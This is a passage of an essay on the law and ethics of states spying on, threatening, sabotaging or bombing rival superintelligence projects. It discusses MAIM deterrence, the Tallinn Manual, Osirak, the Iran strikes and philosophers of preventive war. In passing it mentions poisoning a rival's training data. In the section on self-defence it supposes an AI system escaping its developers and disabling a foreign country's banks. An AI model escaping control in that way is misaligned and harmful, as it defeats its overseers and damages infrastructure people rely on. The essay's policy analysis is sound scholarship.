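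The charge of double standards is stronger. The United States has traditionally distinguished between spying to inform its government, which it accepts, and stealing secrets to enrich companies, which it condemns. Ellis's argument can fit the first category. Private companies build most frontier AI, so an agency that ignored them would know little about a rival's progress. But the same argument would make OpenAI and Anthropic legitimate targets for Chinese agencies. The distinction also depends on how stolen files are used, which a company that finds an intruder can't see. The distinction is even weaker if the government runs its own AI project, or prepares to copy a rival's AGI as CNAS recommends.

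The two governments still announced their AI dialogue 17 days after Ellis's remarks. But the remarks would make inspections harder to negotiate, because a Chinese company could quote them as its reason for refusing to admit an American inspector.

### Which safeguards could a distrustful state check?

One remedy is to let inspectors report only whether the host has complied. Coe and Vaynman think that a third party with this job could in principle remove the trade-off, but that states might not trust it because it might be biased and hide a violation, or because a rival's agents might penetrate it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. Boria can read a one-line report before it leaves the country, but the inspectors may remember details that aren't in it. One American official said in 1999 that those working for UNSCOM did not report separately to Washington while they served, but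 that the government debriefed them afterwards.

The parties would also have to agree on the questions in advance. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. If Arden could keep asking questions, such as whether the run was in the north wing or would end by June, the answers would together give it enough information to target the project.

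A verdict without evidence also has disadvantages for Arden. Other governments can dismiss it more easily, and Arden itself may want proof before trusting a report that Boria is innocent. The inspectors could keep the evidence under seal and release it only in a dispute, but then Boria would have to trust that it would otherwise stay sealed.

Machines are easier to check than people. Suppose Arden supplies ten identical sensors, and Boria installs one chosen at random and takes the other nine apart. If Arden had tampered with one of the ten, Boria would have a 90% chance of taking that one apart, and if Arden had tampered with them all, Boria would be certain to take apart an altered sensor. Boria's engineers would still have to recognise the alteration. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly opened the relay stations and either didn't find the antennas or didn't say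 that they had.

It is harder to confirm that inspectors are separate from intelligence agencies. Boria can check inspectors' contracts, their nationalities and who pays their salaries, all of which Blix's reforms improved, but it can't establish where their loyalty lies. Even when intelligence is supposed to flow only from agencies to inspectors, the inspectors have to tell the agencies what they would like to know, as Blix admitted, and these requests reveal gaps in the inspectors' knowledge. Arden could also separate its verification staff from the officers who plan sabotage, but this would happen inside Arden's government, so Boria would have little more than Arden's word for it.

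Agreed limits on use are the hardest to check because the misuse takes place in another country's offices. The victim may learn of it years later, or only when a missile attack begins. In March 1999 the UN panel on Iraq chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that nobody use the monitoring system for anything beyond its mandate. Amorim (1999) also called for clear rules on who could see sensitive information, in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. Such rules still give an honest official grounds to refuse an improper order, and they make a violation more embarrassing once it comes out.

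The United States and China have already tried a limit of this kind. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement depended on the purpose of the theft, which is much harder to prove than the theft itself. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies for a while, although the decline had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

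Boria should therefore put most trust in devices it can open and reports it can read, and assume that Arden's agencies will eventually see anything that Arden's inspectors see. It can also make that information less useful. An air force gains less from the floor plan of one site if important work can move to others, and an inspector's notes soon go out of date if Boria changes passwords and access routes after each visit. But a rival that learns a training method can keep using it, so Boria has most reason to keep human inspectors away from its code.

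## What international law allows

An officer from Arden who copies files from the Borian complex is probably committing a crime in Boria, but spying usually does not break international law. Threatening to disable the complex is harder to justify under that law, and attacking it is harder still.

The main rules come from the UN Charter and from customary law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as binding. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, interprets both. No general treaty covers hacking by states, so lawyers often turn to the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017, which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-backed centre in Estonia. Jensen (2018), one of those experts, explains in the paper *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that all of them had to accept each rule, while a commentary records their disagreements. More than fifty states discussed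 the draft with the experts, but the manual isn't binding.

### Spying and its methods

The experts agreed that peacetime cyber espionage doesn't in itself break international law, although the method used might. The same is true of older kinds of surveillance. Arden may photograph the Borian complex from orbit, because states accepted early in the space age that satellites could pass over their territory. But Arden would violate Boria's airspace if it flew a drone over the complex without permission, even if the drone's pictures showed less than the satellite's.

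Whether hacking is lawful may depend on where the hacker is. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state could copy files over the internet without breaching any rule, though a few said that a severe enough theft might be unlawful. Most thought an agent who copied the same files to a USB drive inside the complex would violate Boria's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. The rest treated espionage as an exception.

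Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that hacking can break or only a principle behind other rules. Britain said in 2018 that it was only a principle. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised entry into French computer systems by another state might breach its sovereignty. Jensen takes a middle position, arguing that states have applied sovereignty differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and haven't yet settled how it applies to computers.

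The rule against intervention is less of an obstacle to spying. It forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other may decide for itself, such as its economic policy. Secretly reading a laboratory's files would not coerce anyone, but using them to blackmail a minister into closing the laboratory would.

International law doesn't treat stealing commercial secrets differently from other spying either. The G20 countries declared in 2015 that no state should steal such secrets to help its companies, but *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a guide from the CCDCOE in Estonia, reports that most lawyers see no general ban. If Boria spies on Arden's AI companies, Arden's government can therefore call it theft and jail the spies, but might still be unable to show that Boria broke international law.

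Boria may also set traps. It could leave fake model weights where Arden's hackers would find them, with hidden software that runs on the hackers' own computers when they open the file. Most of the experts considered even this kind of trap completely permissible.

A state's consent makes more intrusive monitoring lawful, but only within the limits the state accepted. If Boria signs a treaty that lets inspectors enter a complex to count chips, hiding a microphone there would exceed its consent. Iraq agreed in 1996 to radio relays for the UN's cameras, but that agreement didn't cover any antennas that American technicians may have hidden in the relays. A treaty can also add duties. If it allowed inspection data to be used only for verification, Arden would breach it by passing a floor plan to its air force.

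### When a warning becomes an unlawful threat

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the circumstances described would be unlawful. A state may therefore warn that it will respond with force if a rival attacks it, but it may threaten to bomb a rival's AI facility unless research there stops only if the bombing itself would be lawful.

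The threat needn't be explicit. In 2000, officers on patrol boats from Suriname told the crew of an oil rig working for a Canadian company to leave disputed waters or face the consequences. An arbitration tribunal decided in 2007 that this was a threat of force, though nobody had mentioned guns. The Arden envoy's private mention of the complex's power supply and chief engineer could also count as a threat of force, if Boria's leaders would reasonably understand it as a warning about missiles.

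Poisoning a rival's training data is probably not a use of force, so threatening to do it probably doesn't violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The article doesn't cover the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, but a government that announced the whole ladder would be threatening force. Mazarr's alternative, which threatens retaliation only after an attack, is much easier to defend, provided the retaliation is needed to stop or repel the attack, because international law doesn't allow armed revenge.

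Hendrycks and Khoja reject this way of dividing the cases. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. If they are right about the law, the threat is lawful too. The legality of MAIM's more forceful measures therefore depends on whether a state may use force against an AI project before anyone has used it to attack.

### Sabotage without force

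Under the Tallinn rules, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Suppose Arden alters a file so that Boria's training run produces a useless model. Boria loses time and money, but nothing is physically damaged. If Arden instead switches off the cooling and the servers burn, the effect looks much more like a bombing. Stuxnet physically damaged centrifuges, and many lawyers think it was a use of force, although no state has formally said so.

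In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American specialists Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether these rules would allow the United States to corrupt the data that China uses to train its AI systems. They think such an operation is unlikely to count as force. Whether it is unlawful intervention depends on its aim. It might be coercive if the United States wanted to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a choice that is rightly its own. A carefully limited operation might break no rule, although they stress that they aren't recommending one.

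Their test is hard to reconcile with MAIM. Deterrence works only if the rival knows what it must stop doing, but an announced campaign of sabotage to make Boria abandon fully automated research is an attempt to dictate Boria's choice. Secret sabotage that only slows a project is easier to defend, but it doesn't warn anyone. A government that followed this reading would therefore have a legal reason to keep quiet about the acts that deterrence requires it to explain.

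The conclusion also depends on whether sovereignty is a separate rule, which is unsettled. Corn doubts that it is, so in his view an operation that avoids both force and coercion may be lawful. A government that shares France's view would probably call the same operation a violation as soon as Arden's software entered the complex's computers. Lawyers for Arden and Boria could therefore honestly disagree about whether the sabotage was lawful.

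### Excusing an act that would otherwise be unlawful

Even if an operation breaks a rule, Arden may have a legal ground for it. The possible grounds require different prior events, and only some of them permit force.

| Ground | What must exist first | Can it cover force? | Arden's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | A breach by Boria of a duty owed to Arden | No | Without a treaty, Boria may have broken no duty |
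| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril | Most lawyers say no | Showing that nothing else would work |
| Self-defence | An armed attack or, on a common view, an imminent one | Yes | Research doesn't injure anyone |
| Security Council authorisation | A threat to international peace, as the Council judges it | Yes | Any of five states can veto it |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make a wrongdoer comply with the law. Suppose Boria has promised to admit inspectors and then refuses. Arden might lock the software that assigns jobs to the complex's chips, and offer to unlock it once the inspectors get in. This would be temporary, reversible and closely connected to the broken promise. A countermeasure must also be proportionate, but it needn't be the same kind of act as the breach, so Arden could interfere with Boria's computers even if the breach had nothing to do with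 computers. Arden should normally warn Boria first, although the Tallinn Manual makes an exception where a warning would let the target defeat the measure.

The state that takes a countermeasure bears the risk of being wrong. If the promise never covered the complex, Arden has no excuse for locking the software and owes Boria compensation, even though it used no armed force.

Private ownership creates another difficulty, because a state isn't automatically responsible for what its companies do. It becomes responsible if it directs or effectively controls the conduct, or later adopts it as its own, and courts have set the standard high. In a case Jensen cites, it was not enough that a state had played a decisive part in financing, training and equipping a group and in choosing its targets. If a Borian company runs a reckless experiment on its own initiative, Arden generally can't take countermeasures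 against Boria for the experiment itself. It would have to show that Boria failed in some duty to control the company.

A plea of necessity doesn't require Boria to have done anything wrong. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast. Nobody protested, and international lawyers often cite the bombing as an example of necessity. It seems at first to fit the fear of an AI accident well, since the danger came from a wreck rather than an enemy.

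The conditions for pleading necessity are strict, however. The act must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously damage another state's essential interests. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea because Hungary had not shown that the environmental dangers were sufficiently certain, and could have dealt with them in other ways. The Court accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. An estimated 10% chance of extinction would fall well short of that standard, even if Arden's leaders considered the risk intolerable. A state that helped to create the danger also cannot plead necessity, which would be a serious obstacle for a government running a similar project.

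Even a successful plea of necessity wouldn't justify an air strike on Boria. Most lawyers think necessity can't override the ban on aggressive force, and burning a stranded tanker was a much less serious act than bombing another country.

### Self-defence and the meaning of "imminent"

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, but the United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify a forcible response. If Arden burned out a row of Boria's servers without hurting anyone, the Court's view might leave Boria with no right to respond with force, even though Arden had used force unlawfully. Under the American view, Boria could respond with necessary and proportionate force, and Arden would be unwise to assume that Boria will reject that view.

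The dispute over striking first goes back to 1837, when British troops crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Some lawyers think the Charter replaced this standard with a stricter one, under which a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others think a state may act against an imminent attack. A UN panel of senior officials took that position in 2004 and said that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The Bush administration had claimed a broader right in 2002, arguing that states should adapt the idea of imminence to the abilities and aims of modern enemies.

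The remaining question is how to judge whether an attack is imminent. Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye, in an interview about the Iran strikes, that there must be clear evidence that the other state intends to attack and only a narrow period left in which to prevent it. Under a looser test, an attack can count as imminent if the defender has one last chance to stop it, even if the attack itself may come later. Federica D'Alessandra says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that under this test, the legality of the June 2025 strikes depends on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon at the time.

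The last-chance test appeals to people worried about AI because stopping a superintelligence may be impossible once someone has built it. A state relying on the test must still show that an attack is coming. Arden would have a serious legal argument if it had an authentic order telling Boria's generals to use the finished system to disable Arden's nuclear forces, and the training run was due to end next week. Evidence only that Boria was about to become far more powerful would support the claim that Arden's chance to act was ending, but not the claim that Boria would attack.

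### From Osirak to Iran

The clearest legal judgement on a preventive attack came in 1981. Twelve days after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Council called it a "clear violation of the Charter" and told Israel to refrain from similar attacks or threats of them. The Council also noted that Iraq had accepted inspections, which inspectors had found satisfactory, and described the attack as a serious threat to the whole inspection system. It said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

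After Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, the UN Security Council did nothing, and few governments protested. Syria denied having built the reactor and had little wish to discuss it.

States openly disagreed about whether the attacks on Iran in June 2025 were lawful. The United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'* records the debate in the Security Council. The American delegate invoked collective self-defence, meaning help for an ally that is defending itself. Sierra Leone's delegate replied that the strikes had neither the Council's authorisation nor a clear claim of self-defence against an imminent attack. Pakistan's delegate called attacks on inspected nuclear sites a clear breach of international law. Britain's delegate said that her country hadn't taken part and called for de-escalation, but didn't say whether the strikes were lawful.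 Russia and China wanted the Council to condemn the strikes, but it didn't.

Israel and the United States also sent the Council formal letters setting out their legal case for the strikes. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) finds that case inadequate. It adds that the strikes cut off inspectors' access to Iran's enriched uranium, which makes it harder to argue in retrospect that the strikes were necessary.

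When the same two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Israel's ambassador said they were stopping "an existential threat before it became irreversible" (UN News, 2026). The argument for attacking a superintelligence project is similar. Iran's ambassador replied that talks had still been under way. China's delegate called it shocking that the strikes came during negotiations, and Colombia's rejected any right to attack a country to change its government, according to the United Nations' official summary of the meeting, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*.

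Eleven days later the Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and demanded that they stop. The vote was thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution didn't mention the American and Israeli strikes, as AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported. The Council rejected a competing Russian draft the same day, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

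Lawyers were far more critical of the operation against Iran than most Western governments were. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen report that international lawyers broadly agreed that it went beyond self-defence, because Iran had not attacked and was not about to. Canada and Australia nevertheless supported it. Germany's chancellor said that classifying it under international law would have little effect, and Belgium's foreign minister conceded that it didn't comply with the rules but considered it justified for global security. Spain and Italy denied that it was legal.

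Shany and Cohen offer two possible explanations for the mild reactions. Governments may have regarded the war as illegal but legitimate, as many regarded NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Or they may be returning to a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, under which a state could do whatever its survival required. Shany and Cohen have some sympathy with Israel's predicament but consider such a right very easy to abuse. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply by other lawyers, rejects any softening and calls the attack a war of aggression.

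Neither Israel nor the United States claimed a general right to bomb dangerous research. Israel argued that its fighting with Iran had never really ended. The American position was less clear at first. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concluded in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the official American letter identified no legal basis. In April the department's legal adviser published a fuller defence, based on decades of Iranian hostility and on escalating attacks against the United States, Israel and others (reproduced in part in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

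Arden could not make this argument about Boria if the two had never fought, and neither the United States nor China could easily make it about the other. But the Iran case suggests that a government may face little political penalty for an attack most lawyers consider illegal, especially if the target has few supporters and the attacker can veto a condemnation. China has more supporters than Iran does, and it also has a veto.

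### Could building superintelligence be an attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Corn and Jensen assess China's AI programme under existing rules and find it "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force. Their account of the law is better, although they didn't have superintelligence specifically in mind. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that international law limits a state's weapons only where the state has accepted the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union each built hydrogen bombs that could have destroyed the other as a functioning country, but neither had a legal right to attack the other for building them.

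The strongest reply is that superintelligence, unlike the hydrogen bomb, might leave a rival unable to retaliate. The ICJ came close to this problem in 1996, when it couldn't decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself. It didn't say that a threat to survival creates that right without an armed attack.

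Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the rules to change as officials come to understand the danger. Customary law can change if enough states act differently and accept the new practice as law, and the muted response to the Iran war gives some support to their prediction. But a new rule would apply to every state. If a bid for superintelligence justified force, the United States could lawfully bomb data centres in Inner Mongolia, and China could lawfully bomb them in Texas. American officials who believe that their country is ahead have little reason to endorse that rule.

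The law of self-defence fits an accident even less well. Suppose a Borian AI system escapes from its developers and starts disabling Arden's banks. Nobody in Boria ordered this, so most lawyers would hesitate to call it an armed attack by Boria. The Tallinn experts agreed that a state must take all feasible measures to stop harmful cyber operations from its territory once it knows of serious effects abroad, but they thought it had no duty to monitor its networks or prevent such operations beforehand. Under this rule, Boria would have to act once it knew of the harm to Arden, but it wouldn't have had to make the laboratory safer before the escape.

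Environmental law is more demanding. The ICJ has held that a state planning an industrial project that might cause significant harm across a border must first assess the risk. Arden could argue by analogy that Boria has a duty to assess fully automated AI research before allowing it. The argument is reasonable but untested, and the analogy is imperfect because the Court was dealing with shared rivers and pollution. If the argument succeeded, Boria's failure to supervise a private laboratory would itself breach international law, and Arden could respond with countermeasures, though still not with force.

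### What a treaty banning it would change

If both countries had joined a ban and inspectors found a forbidden training run in Boria, Boria would have broken a legal duty. Arden could then respond with sabotage below the level of force, which it would otherwise struggle to justify. Even a government that regards any intrusion as a violation of sovereignty might consider locking the scheduling software a lawful countermeasure. The inspectors' report would also give Arden evidence of the breach that other governments could examine.

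The treaty would need to settle who may respond to a breach. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that an uninjured state couldn't take countermeasures on behalf of an injured one, and that majority split over whether it could help the injured state with its own. Estonia has since said that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support an injured one, but France disagrees. Every country has an interest in preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, so a treaty could state that a breach injures all its members and let them act together.

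Breaching a treaty ban on AI development wouldn't in itself be an armed attack. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows "protective actions" that can include military strikes, but under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. Any use of force under the draft treaty would therefore still need a legal basis in the Charter.

Members of an agreement could consent in advance to let the others disable a site on their territory if inspectors confirm a forbidden run there and the host refuses to stop it. The African Union's founding treaty similarly includes a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to future force on its own territory, particularly if its government objects at the time. The agreement would be safer if it specified the permitted equipment and methods,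 such as a switch that cuts power to the chips, and excluded missiles.

A country that never joined an AI treaty would owe its members nothing under it. Bombing a rogue data centre there, as Yudkowsky proposes members be ready to do, would be unlawful unless the strike met the test of self-defence or the Security Council authorised it. Members might also leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a member could give notice, start a 100-day training run 90 days later and finish it just over six months after giving notice.

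The Security Council could close most of these gaps. It may authorise force against a threat to international peace before any armed attack, as long as nine members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. It can also impose duties on every country, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 required laws to keep private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution on superintelligence could bind countries that had refused to sign a treaty. But the United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, could each veto the resolution, and each could later veto its enforcement on its own territory.

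### Hitting a data centre in wartime

Once Arden and Boria are fighting, a different set of rules governs what each may attack. These rules bind both sides, whoever started the war, so Arden could start the war unlawfully and still choose its targets lawfully, or the reverse. If Arden opens the war by bombing the complex, the strike must satisfy both sets of rules.

Most data centres are civilian buildings, which neither side in a war may attack. A data centre loses that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. This test appears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined the protocol and the United States hasn't, but the United States accepts the same basic test. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute,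 explains that a centre serving both soldiers and civilians can meet the test.

If one hall of the Borian complex is being used to choose targets for drones that are attacking Arden's troops, that hall is a lawful target. A hall used to train a model that might design better drones in three years is much harder to attack lawfully, because its contribution is only a prediction. One lawyer made a similar point about Iran in the IBA article, saying that the bombed nuclear site had played no part in the fighting and was known to be months or years from holding a weapon. American military lawyers take a broader view and treat some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets, which might include a cloud company that finances the war. Most other governments don't go that far.

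Whether a data centre is a lawful target may depend on facts that outsiders don't have. Amazon's damaged centres in the Gulf were lawful targets only if they were contributing to military operations, as Iran claimed of the one in Bahrain. UNIDIR found no public information that would settle whether they were.

UNIDIR also says that an attacker should ignore backup arrangements when judging the military advantage of a strike. That seems too simple. If Boria's army can move its work to another site within a minute, destroying the first one may bring Arden no definite advantage. Analysts would then need to know about the backups to show that the strike was lawful, as well as to make it effective.

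Even when a building is a lawful target, the attacker must not strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for deciding what is excessive. Most lawyers would count the deaths of patients who foreseeably die because a hospital has lost its computers, but would give little or no weight to a day without food deliveries. The attacker must also choose the less harmful method when it has a practical choice, so if Arden can stop the drone hall by cutting one cable, it shouldn't burn down all four halls.

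Engineers and researchers at the complex are civilians, and they lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Training a general-purpose model or repairing a cooling pump for a cloud service is very unlikely to count as direct participation, but operating the drone software during an attack might. Although the building is a target, Arden can't treat the night-shift workers inside as targets too, and it has to take their likely deaths into account when deciding whether to strike.

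Boria must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, which might mean keeping military work out of halls that serve hospitals and banks. UNIDIR leaves open whether this requires complete physical separation. If Boria rented computing for its army in a neutral country, a strike there would also be a use of force against that country, and Arden would need a separate legal justification for it.

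Lawyers haven't settled whether data can be a target. Most of the Tallinn experts thought the rules protecting civilian "objects" apply only to physical things, so deleting civilian data without damaging any equipment wouldn't normally count as attacking an object. On that view, Arden could erase a Borian company's model weights in wartime more freely than it could break the machines that hold them. The minority objected that losing a country's medical records could hurt civilians more than losing a building.

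## When spying, threatening and attacking can be justified

Erasing a Borian company's model weights might be wrong even if the laws of war let Arden do it, and an illegal act can be right. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, Jeff McMahan accepts that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was clearly illegal but sees a very strong moral case for it. Philosophers have mostly written about spying and striking first with wars, terrorism and nuclear weapons in mind, but much of what they say also applies to AI.

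### Spying on civilians

Cécile Fabre gives a philosophical defence of espionage in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), and answers critics and corrects some of the book's claims in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* (2024). She holds that a government may spy only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, such as an unjust invasion, and only if the spying is necessary, likely to work and proportionate. When these conditions hold, it may even have a duty to spy. It owes that duty to foreigners as well as to its own citizens, because a government that attacks a building without finding out who is inside may kill civilians it could have spared.

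A Borian project that might kill people or subject them to foreign rule could justify spying. Fabre rules out espionage purely for economic gain, so Arden could not justify spying just to make its companies richer. Bellaby adds that economic espionage against one company also harms workers, customers and investors who have done nothing to deserve it.

Arden doesn't need proof before it starts. Fabre thinks agents can act rightly on good evidence that later turns out to be misleading. In the book, she wrote that the first grounds for using data collected in bulk had to come from open sources, but she now accepts that an ally or an informer can supply them.

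Agencies often have to watch people before they know whether those people are a threat. In *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, Ross Bellaby (2021) proposes a "ladder of escalation" for such cases. An agency begins with methods that do little harm and moves to harsher ones only if its findings justify them. People loosely connected with a threat may face mild intrusion, but nothing worse unless evidence shows deeper involvement. In a later paper on intelligence work that uses AI, Bellaby weighs how severe and how close the threat is, how strong the evidence is, and how responsible the target is.

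Suppose Boria has 10,000 AI researchers and 20 of them work on a secret project. Arden could read everybody's messages, but that would invade the privacy of 9,980 people who have nothing to do with the project. It could instead start with public records and find that 200 researchers have stopped publishing and that 30 of those have moved to the town beside the complex. It might then look at where those 30 people travel. Reading someone's private messages would require evidence about that person, and bugging a bedroom would require much stronger evidence.

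Bellaby suggests that holding a particular job or possessing important information can make someone a legitimate target. That is plausible for an army officer who chose to work in national security, but much less so for a researcher who joined a company to improve translation software and happened to overhear important information. Fabre's account distinguishes between them better. A researcher who knowingly helps to build a dangerous system, or wrongly stays silent about it, has a weaker complaint against being spied on. Arden may spy on an innocent colleague only if the aim is important enough to outweigh the wrong done to them.

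Arden may also want someone inside the project to share information about it. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist who worked for Siemens, gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about Germany's military electronics. Nobody had authorised him, but Fabre thinks he was justified. She argues that betraying one's country can even be a duty when it would prevent serious violations of rights, and that people more responsible for the wrong must accept greater risks to stop it. Boria's chief designer might therefore have to risk prison to expose a reckless project, while a cooling technician who had only guessed what the building was for would not.

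Recruiters have duties too. The technician is free to refuse an offer of money or asylum, but not blackmail. *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* (Dudai, 2023) accepts Fabre's view that pressure as well as incentives can sometimes be justified. Pressure is easiest to justify when the person already has a duty to help, and Arden can seldom be sure of that when it doesn't know what the project is for. It should rely on offers, tell the technician honestly how likely capture is, and weigh the danger of a long prison sentence when deciding whether to go ahead.

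### Who is coercing whom?

The dispute over threats is partly about which side is the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that threatening to sabotage it preserves "some balance of power".

Both sides may be describing their opponents accurately. If Boria builds a system that would let it dictate to everyone else, it is acting alone and may coerce others later. Arden's threat to wreck the system unless Boria stops is unilateral too, and it is already coercive. Coercion can be justified, but Hendrycks and Khoja have to show that Boria's project is an unjust threat. They mostly assume this by describing the project as a bid for dominance. But a company could get close to superintelligence while trying to sell a better research assistant,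 even if its government has no plan to dominate anyone.

Preserving the balance of power isn't enough to justify the threat either. A country can lose relative power without being wronged. If Boria grows richer because its companies invent better medicines, Arden will be weaker in any future quarrel, but it has no right to burn down their laboratories.

The danger of an accident is a better argument. A laboratory that automates its research with poor safeguards exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, whatever its leaders intend. Hendrycks and Khoja raise this danger too, but it justifies threats only against reckless projects. If Boria made its project safe, Arden would have to withdraw the threat, even if Boria was about to take the lead. Most supporters of MAIM would find that hard to accept.

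### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

International law forbids threats of unlawful force, but the moral question is less settled. In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a paradox in nuclear deterrence. It seems wrong to intend to kill millions of people in revenge, yet forming that intention might be the best way to prevent a war in which millions would die. Kavka thought it could be right to form the intention even though carrying it out would be wrong. Fabre reaches a similar conclusion about some blackmail. A spy might be permitted to threaten to reveal an official's secret in order to make him do his duty, but not to reveal it if he refuses.

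Arden's leaders could try to avoid the problem by bluffing. But to make the threat believable, pilots would have to train and officers would have to write plans, and a later government that didn't know the threat was a bluff might carry out the plans.

The paradox also gives less support to MAIM than to nuclear deterrence. Supporters of nuclear deterrence hope that nobody will ever carry out the threat, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to use some sabotage as a warning, which would harm real people's work and services. Arden should therefore threaten only what it could justify doing, which might include spoiling a reckless training run. Threats to attack assets unrelated to AI, at the top of the MAIM ladder, are the hardest to defend because they treat people with no part in the project as hostages.

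### Striking before an attack is certain

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike slightly before an attack is imminent if its enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt met this standard. He objected to preventive war because it kills soldiers who were not threatening anyone. This objection is stronger for a strike on an AI complex, where most of the dead would probably be civilians.

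In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) reduces the case for preventive war to two claims, that the state's security is worth defending and that fighting now is better than fighting later. He thinks a general permission based on these claims would allow far too many wars. Leaders would have to guess what a rival might do years later, and reasonable people disagree about such guesses, while fear makes people judge them badly. The permission would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, since each would know that the other might act on it.

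Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which combine militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of using it and a growing ability to threaten others. An attack by such a state may be very likely even if it isn't coming soon, so he judges imminence by probability instead of time and gives 80% as a possible threshold. A 10% chance of attack each year adds up to more than 80% in a little over 15 years, but Luban denies that small risks accumulated this way make an attack imminent. He would allow only the likely victim to strike, and only against a deliberate physical threat. Lost prosperity doesn't count, because otherwise Japan could have used the same argument to defend its attack on Pearl Harbor.

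The exception for rogue states that make deliberate threats covers little of what people fear about superintelligence. If a state had invaded two neighbours and announced that AI would help it conquer a third, the third might be justified in acting against it. But the exception doesn't apply to an ordinary great power just because it builds a data centre, and it doesn't cover accidents.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention, and Predation*, explains how permission to strike first can cause wars. When countries generally don't attack first, each can wait more safely, and its waiting makes the others safer too. Once first strikes become acceptable, each side has to worry that the other will attack out of fear, so two countries that would both prefer peace may have reason to attack. Shue makes a narrow exception for striking first against terrorists who would try to kill people whatever anyone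 else did. Boria is different because its decisions depend partly on what Arden does. If Arden claimed a right to bomb dangerous AI projects, Boria would have more reason to attack Arden's bombers first. A vague rule would make this worse, since even harmless laboratories couldn't be sure they were exempt.

McMahan nevertheless thinks a preventive attack can be just. In one example, you will be completely paralysed in a week, and an enemy has told you he will kill you then. You have read his detailed plans, the police don't believe you, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy first, because he has already begun to carry out a murder and you couldn't defend yourself later. People who expect superintelligence to be unstoppable are in a similar position, but they usually have no evidence like the enemy's written plans.

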